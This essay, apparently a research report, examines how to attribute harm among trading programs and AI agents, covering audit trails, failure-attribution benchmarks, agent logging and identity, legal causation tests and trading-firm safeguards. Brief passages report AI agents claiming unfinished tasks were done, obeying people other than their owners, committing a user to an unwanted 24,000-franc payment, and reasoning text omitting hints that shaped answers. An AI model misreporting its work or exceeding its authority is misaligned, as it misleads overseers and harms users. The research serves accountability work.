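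CAT follows an order from one firm to the next. Suppose a saver asks broker A to sell 1,000 shares. Broker A reports receiving the order, under its own identifier, and passes it to broker B. Both report the handoff, A as sender and B as receiver. Broker B sends the order to an exchange, which reports its arrival and then its execution, change or cancellation. FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, links these identifiers in what it calls a "daisy chain" and assigns a single number to the order's full history. Because two firms report each handoff, a false or missing report from one should show up as a mismatch with the other's.

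A separate code, the CAT Customer ID, stands for the customer. Under a design the SEC accepted in 2020, each broker scrambles the customer's tax number before sending it, and CAT converts the result into the code. The same customer gets the same code at every broker, so regulators can follow that customer's trading across accounts and markets without knowing who the customer is. To learn the name, they have to ask a broker.

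CAT would still have been of limited use on 6 May 2010. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would have contained neither Waddell & Reed's sales nor Sarao's orders. Regulators would have seen the stock-market side of the crash in detail, but would have had to match it against CME's futures records.

Clock differences can also make it hard to tell which agent acted first. Under a rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026, firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, and those used only for manual orders within a second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two brokers who both met the 50-millisecond limit could therefore have clocks as much as 100 milliseconds apart. Share orders took only a few milliseconds to follow Chicago's prices during the flash crash, so with clocks that far apart,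 an effect could be recorded as happening before its cause.

CAT also records what trading programs did much better than what they saw. It holds the public price feed, but the SEC has waived the original plan's requirement to link that feed to the orders. An analyst has to work out what a program saw from the times, and a firm that bought a faster private feed will have seen something else. CAT doesn't store the program's code or settings either. European rules go slightly further, since Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/580 requires trading venues' order records to identify the person or algorithm behind the decision to trade. An investigator can use that identifier to find out which program to ask the firm about, but not how the program worked that day.

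### The cost of the record and who may see it

In 2016 the SEC expected CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and their 2026 budget, after several rounds of savings, is about $156 million. Much of the increase came from higher volume. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT received 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times as many. At that volume, the 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million records, less than half the $3.80 implied by the original estimates.

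In 2023 the SEC approved a scheme that let the exchanges pass the whole cost of the database on to brokers. A brokers' association and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged it in court, and a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit (2025), threw it out. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) points out that the court left the database itself alone. The SEC issued a new funding order in March 2026, and the same two parties sued again, this time with support from the *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026).

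Part of the quarrel was about control. Each exchange has a vote on the committee that runs CAT, so companies that own several exchanges have several votes. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that critics complain this gives those companies too much say over budgets and design. SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, argued in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that flaws in CAT's funding and governance had led to "insular decision making" and the cost overruns, and asked for Congress to fund the system.

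Privacy concerns did more to change what the record contains. The original design included customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and the names and addresses of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they had already collected. The American Securities Association, the brokers' group behind the lawsuits, had called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*, Randall (2026) reported in July that the association had renewed its demand that CAT drop identifiers for ordinary investors after case files leaked from the SEC itself. Since the names are already gone, that would presumably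 mean dropping the customer code.

Removing names slows investigators somewhat, because they now have to get them by manual request or from the blue sheets, the older system whose gaps CAT was meant to fill. Removing the code as well would do more damage, because a trader who spread a scheme over five brokers would look like five customers. It seems a sensible compromise to keep the record under a code and store the name elsewhere until someone has a reason to ask for it.

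In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it still needed CAT. On 20 November it proposed taking ownership of the data. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC, and Congress would pay. The plan would save more than $100 million a year, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

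### Finding the faulty step among AI agents

CAT depends on a rule that every firm in the chain must report to one place in one format, and on share orders being small, standard objects with few possible outcomes. AI agents mostly lack both conditions. They send each other free text, and a single task can include hundreds of messages, web searches and file changes.

Even identifying which version of an agent was running takes more than one version number. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe an agent as three parts: a language model, a *harness* that turns the model's text into actions and feeds back the results, and a *scaffold* that gives it tools and memory. Different companies may supply each part, and any part can change without the others. A full record would need the version of all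 three, along with the agent's instructions and the contents of its memory at the time.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could identify which agent caused a failure by reading a complete log. Their benchmark, Who&When, consists of failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents shared a task, such as answering a question that required searching the web. Some of the systems were built by hand and others by an algorithm.

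Annotators labelled each run with the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, defined as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have turned failure into success. They judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the task with the corrected action, and settled uncertain cases by discussion. The labels are therefore careful opinions and may sometimes be wrong.

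The researchers compared three ways of using a model to investigate. In the first, they gave it the whole log and asked which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. In the second, they showed it one step at a time and asked after each whether the decisive mistake had just occurred. In the third, a binary search, they asked which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remained.

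Reading the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, and reading it one step at a time worked best for finding the step. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Accuracy was lower on longer logs. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now.

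Later methods have improved on them considerably, particularly at identifying the step that caused the failure. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) prompted the model to guess the hidden cause of each failure, propose the smallest correction and predict how the run would have gone with it. This method found the right step in 47.5 percent of the algorithm-built runs and 29.3 percent of the hand-built ones, compared with 16.7 and 12.1 percent for the earlier approach. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) turned tool specifications and company policies into checks, applied them at every step, and gave the violations to a model as evidence. On 115 failed runs, this located the critical step more reliably than simply asking a model.

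Neither result transfers easily to emergent harm. *AgentRx* detects broken constraints, and there may be none when every agent followed its rules. Who&When assumes that one mistake decided the outcome, but in the book loop, correcting either seller's factor would have stopped the price from climbing. Under the rule of taking the earliest step, the blame would fall on whichever seller happened to move first, so even a model with a perfect benchmark score could give an arbitrary answer.

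The benchmark also provides a complete log of the run, which a real investigator may never get. Solozobov scored four kinds of automated system on whether they naturally produce six types of evidence, including the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems with fixed rules produced five of the six, and systems of AI agents produced none in full. These scores come from one author's analysis of designs, not from measurements of working systems, and a zero seems harsh when any developer can log an agent's messages. But the reasoning behind it is sound, because when one agent delegates to another through a commercial service, the evidence for a single decision ends up in several places and nobody holds all of it.

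### Logging the handoffs

The obvious remedy is to log every handoff, as CAT does. When agent A gives agent B a task, A records what it sent, B records what it received, and both entries carry the same number.

Software engineers already have standards for recording which program did what. *Trace Context*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium, attaches an identifier to a request so that each program handling it can log its part under that identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common log formats, has added fields for AI systems, such as the model's name, the agent's name and the tools the agent called. A developer who uses both can easily record the timing of each step, a form of agent identity and some version information.

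By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers, because it is bulky and often confidential. An investigator would then know that agent A called agent B at 14:03 and received a reply two seconds later, but not the text of either message. The trace can also break when a request passes from one company to another. *Trace Context* allows a firm to replace an incoming identifier with a new one for security reasons, and the two parts of the trace then no longer share an identifier.

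How serious this problem is depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can require complete logging. In the second, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, which could include a common log format and a commitment to share records after an accident. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A firm can keep its own half of each conversation, but it can only request the other half unless it sues or the law requires such records to be kept and shared.

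Firms have legitimate reasons to refuse, since a log of prompts may contain customers' data and reveal how a company built its agent. CAT's history suggests that even the sponsors of a shared record can become reluctant to hold personal details. One compromise is for each firm to keep its own text and add only a timestamp and a *hash* to the shared record. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text is altered. Investigators could then check that a log produced later is the original, provided the firm still has it.

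### Knowing whose agent it was

A handoff log is useful only if the names in it reliably identify the agents. On the open internet, an agent can usually use any name, and its owner can run many copies of it. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers agent identity and security, among other subjects. NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on adapting existing standards for logins and permissions to software agents. In the basic technique, which is familiar, an agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against a register that links the key to an owner.

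A signature proves which key an agent used, but an investigator also needs to know on whose behalf the agent acted. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, some agents obeyed people other than their owners. In such cases, a record that correctly names the agent and its owner is misleading unless it also names the person who gave the instruction. If agents delegate to other agents, the record needs to show who gave each instruction and what authority came with it.

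Share trading offers a partial model. Anyone who trades two million shares or $20 million in shares in a day, or ten times either amount in a month, must register with the SEC as a large trader. The SEC issues the trader a number, which the trader must give to every broker it uses. Small traders are exempt, which limits the burden. A similar threshold would work less well for agents, because harm may come from many small agents doing the same thing at once.

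### Running it again with one agent changed

With a good enough record, an investigator can restore the system to its state just before a suspect step, replace one agent's action or the agent itself, and let the system run from there. If the harm disappears, the change mattered.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *AgenTracer* to produce training data for failure attribution. They replayed failed runs with corrected actions and planted errors in successful runs, so that they knew where the fault was. A small model trained on the results beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18 percent. Labels made this way are more trustworthy than opinions formed by reading logs, because someone has run the alternative.

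One obstacle is that a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model with deliberate randomness switched off, and received 80 different answers. The answers varied because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how rounding errors add up, which occasionally changes a word. An agent's behaviour can thus depend on how busy the provider was, which a log of the conversation would not record. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size had no effect, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. A firm that rents a model usually cannot make that change.

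Investigators can handle this by replaying the incident many times and comparing how often the harm recurs. Suppose it recurs in 60 of 100 replays with the original agent and in 20 of 100 with a more cautious one. The original agent evidently made the harm more likely. But the harm would have occurred fairly often without that agent, and sometimes did not occur with it, so nobody can be sure what the agent contributed to the actual incident.

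The outside world is harder to restore than the model. In an exact replay, the investigator can feed each agent the web pages and messages it received the first time. Those recordings stop being valid once the changed agent acts differently. If it asks a supplier for 50 units when the original asked for 500, the investigator has no recorded reply and must simulate the supplier. If another company owns the supplier's agent, the investigator will have neither its model nor its instructions, and the result will depend partly on guesswork. Aldrich and colleagues' simulated flash crash had the same weakness.

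### Records that agents write about themselves

Many logs of AI agents contain the agents' own accounts of what they did, such as work summaries, notes in memory files, and explanations of choices. These accounts can be wrong, though investigators will be tempted to rely on them because they are easy to read. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

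Written reasoning has similar problems even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. An investigator who treated that text as a record of the decision would usually have missed the hint's influence.

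Engineers can protect a log against later tampering by chaining its entries. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so deleting or editing a line breaks every link after it. Solozobov's scheme includes such a chain and sequence numbers that would reveal missing entries. However, the chain doesn't verify that an entry was accurate when it was written, so if an agent misreports its work, the log will preserve the error.

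A record is safer to rely on when it comes from something the agent does not control. If an agent reports that it paid an invoice, the bank's entry is better evidence than the agent's summary. The harness can also log the payment request before the model describes it.

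## Tests for deciding which agent caused the harm

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have several tests for deciding which program caused a harm, and these tests can give different results for the same events. Even a record complete enough to replay the events with one program changed does not settle the question.

A hypothetical market shows how the tests differ. Its price collapses if 60 or more units are sold at once. Five programs with different owners each sell 20 units at the same moment, 100 in total, and the price collapses.

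### But-for causes and sufficient sets

None of the five sales is a *but-for cause* of the collapse under the usual test of causation in fact. If any one program had stayed out, the other four would still have sold 80 units and the price would have collapsed anyway. Sales of 60 units would have been just enough to cause the collapse, so three programs would have had to stay out to prevent it. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that its own program made no difference.

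US courts nevertheless begin with this test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court of Massachusetts kept it as the standard for most cases, "including those involving multiple alleged causes". The court followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, which had dropped an older test based on "substantial factors". The older test would not have counted the sellers as causes either. Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation* explains that the original version required a cause to be enough by itself to produce the harm, and 20 units would not have been enough.

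The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different approach, which Richard Wright developed into the NESS test. A *NESS cause* is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. If the sellers are labelled A to E, then A, B and C together sold 60 units, which was sufficient. Without A, that set would have sold only 40, which was not sufficient. A is therefore a NESS cause, and the other four are too by the same reasoning.

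The Restatement partly accepts this idea. According to Sebok (2024), section 27 counts two wrongful acts as factual causes of an injury if they cause it simultaneously and each would have been enough alone. The official comments extend the rule to acts that are sufficient only as a group, so the five sellers would probably qualify. But that volume of the Restatement covers physical and emotional harm, not trading losses. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) also calls the rule seldom used and notes that the Institute was under pressure to abandon it.

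In *The Financial Conduct Authority (Appellant) v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in a dispute over insurance for businesses interrupted by Covid. The insurers argued for a but-for test, under which a local outbreak made no difference if the rest of the epidemic would have closed the business anyway. The court preferred a more flexible approach (Pointon, Thompson and Soar, 2021). It compared the outbreaks to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. The analogy seems close, but the judges were interpreting insurance contracts, so the decision does not settle what a claimant must prove against five careless sellers.

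### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes using *structural equations*, which state how each event depends on others. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) sets out the definition with legal uses in mind. For the five sellers, an investigator gives each program a variable that is 1 if it sold and 0 if it did not. One equation states that the price collapses if total sales are at least 60. The investigator can then set any variable by hand and work out the result.

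A sale counts as an actual cause of the collapse if it meets three conditions. First, the sale and the collapse both happened. Second, the collapse depends on that sale under some *contingency*, meaning a change to other variables. The collapse must also still follow from the sale if the investigator makes only some of those changes, or keeps the intermediate events as they actually were. Third, the cause must include nothing unnecessary. A's sale passes under the contingency that D and E do not sell, because the total sold is then 60 units with A's sale and 40 without it.

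Halpern's 2015 version lets investigators hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under it, no single sale is a cause, but any three sales together are, and each sale belongs to at least one such cause.

Halpern stresses that every finding is relative to a model. An investigator who includes no variable for the exchange's safeguards cannot find that their absence was a cause. The range of values a variable can take can also matter. In an example Halpern takes from Wright, one firm discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The second firm is not a cause if the first could only discharge 15 units or none, but it is a cause if the first could have discharged 4, because the second firm's 13 units would then have determined whether the injury occurred. Likewise, whether a small seller caused a crash may depend on whether a large seller's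 program had an adjustable order size or only an on-off switch.

### Degrees and shares

The tests so far give only a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a *degree of responsibility*, equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. For each seller, N is 2 because two others would have to drop out before its sale became decisive, so its degree is 1/3. If only three programs had sold, each would have been decisive and had a degree of 1. In an 11–0 election, five votes must change before any of the others is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

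A court that used these degrees to divide damages would collect more than the full amount, because the five sellers' degrees add up to 5/3. Halpern also admits that the formula is naive and mentions an alternative, (1/2)^N, which would give each seller 1/4.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce shares. To calculate it, one considers every order in which the five sellers could arrive and, for each order, gives the credit to the seller who tips the market. Here that is always the third to arrive. Each seller comes third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each gets a 1/5 share.

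The two measures can differ when the sellers are not equal in size. Suppose instead that one program sells 40 units and three others sell 20 each, again making 100. In a random order, the large program tips the market if it arrives second or third, so its Shapley share is 1/2 and each small program's is 1/6. But all four have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the large program becomes decisive if one small one drops out, and a small one becomes decisive if the large one does. The degree depends on how many agents would have had to behave differently, regardless of their size, so it is a poor guide to who should pay.

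Neither number reflects fault. A spoofer and a pension fund that each sold 20 units would get the same result on both.

### When the sales come in sequence

Now suppose the programs sell one after another, each programmed to sell regardless of what the others do. The third sale brings the total to 60, and the price collapses. The fourth and fifth programs sell after the collapse.

It seems obvious that only the first three sellers caused the collapse, yet the but-for test doesn't identify them as causes. Without the first seller, the fourth would have brought the total to 60 a moment later. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, although Billy's would have broken it otherwise. A court can still use the but-for test by asking whether the collapse would have happened when it did, since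 it would have come later if any one of the first three hadn't sold.

Halpern thinks pre-emption exposes a gap in the NESS test. The first, second and fourth sales also add up to 60, and the test lacks a definition of "sufficient" that would exclude them. Wright discusses a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison works. He says the poison would be a cause only if she was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that poisoning the tea and her drinking it were sufficient for her death either way.

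The Halpern-Pearl definition handles the case if the investigator adds a variable for whether each sale reached an unbroken market. The fourth and fifth sales did not, so they are not causes and have a degree of responsibility of 0. For the first three, the degree depends on which contingencies the investigator allows. If the investigator may hold fixed that the last two sales came too late, each of the first three is decisive and has a degree of 1. If that seems too artificial, the last two sales must be removed instead, and the degree is 1/3. The Shapley value is calculated over imagined orders of the sales, so the real order affects it only if the outcome is defined as the collapse at that moment.

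| Measure | All at once | In sequence: sellers 1–3 | In sequence: sellers 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause of any collapse | No | No | No |
| But-for cause of the collapse at that moment | No | Yes | No |
| NESS cause | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Halpern-Pearl cause (original version) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1 or 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley share, any collapse | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
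| Shapley share, collapse at that moment | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |

All of this assumes that every program would have sold whatever the others did. Suppose instead that the fourth and fifth were stop-loss programs that sell only after a collapse. Without the first seller, the total would have stopped at 40 and the last two would never have sold. Each of the first three is then a but-for cause. The sales and their times are identical in both versions, so an investigator can't tell which one happened from an audit trail that lacks the programs' code or settings.

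### Programs that react to each other

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) addresses this problem. The title refers to a standard model in which several agents act over time, each seeing only part of the situation and following a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent knows.

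One objection to the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation is that it goes wrong when one agent watches another. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. An assassin sees the bodyguard choose the water, poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, if the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead. A market maker that posts its buy orders on one exchange, while a hostile program deliberately sells on another, could get the same undeserved blame.

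Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if its agent would have known the same things in the imagined version of events, and only part of the background contingency if the agent would have known something different. The bodyguard's action is not in the set because changing the assassin's action alone would have prevented the outcome.

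Triantafyllou and colleagues also prevent an agent from lowering its degree of responsibility by having a fallback plan. Suppose a poisoner would have tried again a minute later if the first attempt had not gone ahead. Preventing the death now takes two changes, so Chockler and Halpern's formula cuts the poisoner's degree from 1 to 1/2. The owner of a trading program could halve their responsibility in the same way, by setting the program to resend any harmful order that failed to go out. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the agent's own fallback actions out of the count, so the degree stays at 1.

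Researchers simulated a card game to see how often the definitions differ. Two agents played as a team against two opponents, and the researchers examined games the agents failed to win. With six cards each, the agents took 12 actions between them. By the researchers' standard, in at least half of the six-card games examined, the Halpern-Pearl definition (2015 version) wrongly counted two or more actions as parts of causes, and the but-for definition wrongly counted three or more. Correcting such errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 percent depending on the formula. Even one drawn game with five cards had 19 combinations of cause and contingency.

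The researchers knew every policy and every random draw in these games, and their program searched all the alternatives. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) reduce the computation needed by using Monte Carlo tree search, which focuses the search on promising alternatives. Their method still requires knowing what the other agents would have done.

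### Legal cause and the programs in between

Causation in fact is too broad a test on its own, because even whoever sold the five owners their computers may be a but-for cause of the collapse. Courts therefore also require *legal cause*, often called proximate cause, which limits liability to consequences closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. CALI's *Negligence*, a torts textbook, describes this second step as a policy decision.

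Foreseeability matters a great deal, and Chockler and Halpern offer a numerical counterpart. An agent's *degree of blame* is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew before acting. Suppose a seller's owner thought it equally likely that none, two or four of the other programs would sell. The seller's degree of responsibility would be 0, 1 or 1/3 respectively, so its degree of blame is the average, 4/9. If the owner had been sure that no other program would sell, the degree of blame would be 0. Halpern adds that a court may prefer to consider what the person should have known, and a careful owner would rarely assume that no one else runs a similar program.

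A later act by someone else can also break the legal connection between a defendant and the harm, but courts usually require that the act was not reasonably foreseeable. If program A sells, and the falling price triggers B's stop-loss order and then C's, A's owner can hardly argue that those reactions were unforeseeable, because such programs are common. A's owner has a better argument if a hacker has taken over C.

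AI agents make these judgements harder, since one agent may pass a task to another whose next step nobody specified. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Neither he nor the developer could have predicted that particular deal, but it is easy to foresee, in general terms, that an agent with permission to negotiate might commit its user to an unwanted payment. Yao accepts that courts can use general descriptions like this to find that someone owed a duty, but doubts that they help much in dividing fault among several parties.

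Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove causation and everything else the claim requires.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a simpler rule, the Downstream Principle. An agent that receives an input is responsible for choosing to act on it, so responsibility falls on the last agent free to refuse, and ultimately on that agent's owner. This gives deployers a good reason to check what their agents accept. As a complete rule, it seems too lenient on whoever sends bad inputs, especially if they do so to provoke a reaction. It also cannot identify a single responsible party in a loop like the booksellers', where each program was downstream of the other.

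### Could Sarao have foreseen the crash?

Aldrich and colleagues argue that nobody could have foreseen the 2010 flash crash, even if Sarao's spoof orders were a but-for cause. They compare the market that afternoon to a physical system close to a tipping point, in which any of millions of actions, including Sarao's, might have started the fall. If they are right, many innocent traders may also have been but-for causes, so but-for causation alone is of little help in deciding who should be liable.

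The answer depends largely on how the harm is described. Sarao placed the orders to push the price down, so a false price was both foreseeable and intended. Courts tend to hold deliberate wrongdoers responsible for more remote consequences than careless ones. Since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, a claimant could argue that a 5 percent fall is the same kind of harm as a tiny one. The defence would answer that paying a slightly wrong price is a different kind of harm from trading in a market with almost no buyers. Sarao had run the program on other days without a crash, which supports the defence.

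Sarao could not easily blame the programs that traded between his orders and the crash, since any that sold because they mistook his orders for real supply did what he wanted. A firm that stopped trading because its price feed had become unreliable is a better candidate for an intervening cause. On balance, the foreseeability argument works well against a claim for the whole crash, but poorly against a claim by someone who traded at a price his orders had distorted.

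### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) presents a theorem that, in some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility can meet four reasonable-sounding conditions. The paper models the group as a network, with arrows showing who influences whom. The theorem concerns loops that include at least one human and one AI agent. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, which advises a physician, whose updates feed back into the diagnostic model.

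The theorem uses two measures of an AI agent's autonomy. *Executive autonomy* is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve. *Epistemic autonomy* is the share of the information in its beliefs that cannot be inferred from the supervisor's beliefs. *Compound autonomy* is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second has a compound autonomy of 0.72.

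The division of responsibility must then satisfy these conditions for every type of outcome:

- Attributability: only agents that had a causal effect on the outcome receive a share.
- Foreseeability Bound: no agent's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given that agent's action and what it knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one agent's share is above some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

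Let *a* be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop, and *k* the number of members, human and artificial. Tibebu and Shemtaga first argue that no member can foresee an outcome of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can exceed 1 − *a* either, so the shares total at most *k*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, a threshold they call the Accountability Horizon, this maximum is below 1 and the shares cannot add up to 1.

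For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In the researchers' example of a trading system, the autonomy score *a* is 0.621, so the shares of responsibility can add up to as much as 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, and the conditions appear compatible. If *a* rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The threshold rises with the length of the loop, reaching 0.9 for ten members. These autonomy scores are invented, and the researchers' tests on 3,000 random networks check only that the formulas behave as intended. The theorem doesn't cover loops made up entirely of programs, like the booksellers'.

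The final arithmetic is sound, but its assumptions are open to serious objections. The Foreseeability Bound uses a probability as a ceiling on responsibility, but the law does not use foreseeability this way. Suppose a speeding driver has a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, and does. Under the bound, the driver's share of responsibility could be at most 0.001, even if nobody else contributed. The conditions therefore conflict in an ordinary road accident with no AI involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but they reach this conclusion by assuming that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1.

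The argument that autonomy leads to poor foresight is also incomplete. One version of the limit in the appendix includes how likely the outcome was anyway, but the main result does not. If a market collapsed on nine days out of ten, everyone could foresee a collapse with a probability of 0.9, however autonomous the programs were. The proof also assumes that anyone outside the loop has no effect on what happens inside it. But a developer who chose an agent's settings does have an effect, and could take some of the responsibility that the members of the loop cannot.

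In one respect, the problem is harder than the theorem implies. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow AI agents to hold shares of responsibility, but a court can only make people and companies pay. If only humans can hold shares and a loop contains just one human, that person must take the whole share. The researchers' limit on foresight would rule this out whenever compound autonomy is above zero.

### Whether strict or collective liability escapes it

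The theorem does not apply to strict liability, because strict liability drops the Foreseeability Bound. A legislature could assign the whole loss to the deployer of one agent in the loop if that agent contributed to the harm. The deployer then has a causal connection, at least one share is large, and the shares add up to 1. This works at any level of autonomy. Full allocation therefore does not require giving up causation, although Tibebu and Shemtaga make it look that way by offering a choice between three packages and putting Attributability and the Foreseeability Bound in the same one.

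Dropping only Attributability does not resolve the conflict. The researchers assume that an agent has some foresight of an outcome if and only if it has some causal effect on it. An agent with no causal effect therefore has zero foresight, so the Foreseeability Bound still keeps its share of responsibility at zero. The researchers say elsewhere that the conflict disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, but under their own assumptions this is true only if the individual limits on foresight are dropped as well.

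Under collective liability, if the members pool their knowledge and the group is responsible for no more than they could jointly foresee, Tibebu and Shemtaga expect the same conflict to arise at a higher level of autonomy. If the group must instead pay for whatever anyone foresaw, the conflict disappears, but for the same reason as under strict liability. Dropping Completeness also removes the conflict, but it leaves victims to bear part of their loss.

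Under strict liability, a court would not have to measure anyone's autonomy or foresight, but it would still have to decide which contributors are liable. All five sellers in the market example are NESS causes, so the rule would have to specify whether one of them pays, all of them pay, or the exchange pays instead.

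## Duties on the firms that run programs and the venues where they meet

Financial regulators require every firm that runs trading programs to keep certain safeguards, and after a disruption they check whether the firms had them. They can punish a firm for a missing safeguard without proving that its program caused the disruption, and they rarely try to prove which program did. In the hypothetical market of five sellers, a regulator would ask each owner what limits it had put on its program's orders.

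### The US market access rule

Only brokers and other members can send orders directly to a US stock exchange, each under its own identifying code. By 2010 many brokers were lending their codes to customers such as hedge funds, whose programs sent orders straight to the exchange. Some brokers didn't check any of these orders before they reached the exchange, an arrangement known as naked access. These brokers were legally responsible for all trading under their codes but might not know what that trading was.

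The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended naked access. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, a few months before the flash crash, and illustrated the danger with a calculation. A faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

Under this rule, numbered 15c3-5, a broker must check orders automatically before they reach the exchange. The checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. The broker must control the checks itself, but it may assign some of them to another registered broker that is better placed to carry them out. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify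 each year that the system complies.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed". This sounds much like reasonable care in negligence, but the SEC does not have to show that anyone lost money.

Each broker sets its own limits, so it can satisfy the rule on paper by setting them too high to ever block an order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page on what its examiners find, lists unreasonable limits among common failings, along with missing records of why a firm considered its limits reasonable. An examiner needs those records to understand the firm's choice, just as an investigator needs to know why a bank set its fraud threshold at 0.75.

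### Testing and switching off under EU rules

The US rule concentrates on orders, while the EU also regulates how firms develop and test their programs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm to test a trading program before using it or substantially changing it. The tests must show that the program does not behave in unintended ways, complies with the regulation and the venue's rules, and will not contribute to disorderly trading. These requirements cover all three meanings of "following the rules" and add a condition about the program's effect on the market.

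A firm can only partly test that last condition. It can run its program on old prices or simulate a sudden fall, but it does not have its competitors' programs.

The regulation also requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once on every venue. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, clarified that a firm does not need to connect all its systems to a single button, as long as it can withdraw the orders immediately in an emergency.

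Someone designated by the firm's senior management must authorise each new program and each substantial change to an existing one. In the United States, people who design or significantly modify brokers' trading algorithms must register with FINRA. Both rules resemble Thompson's proposal to decide in advance who must oversee a structure.

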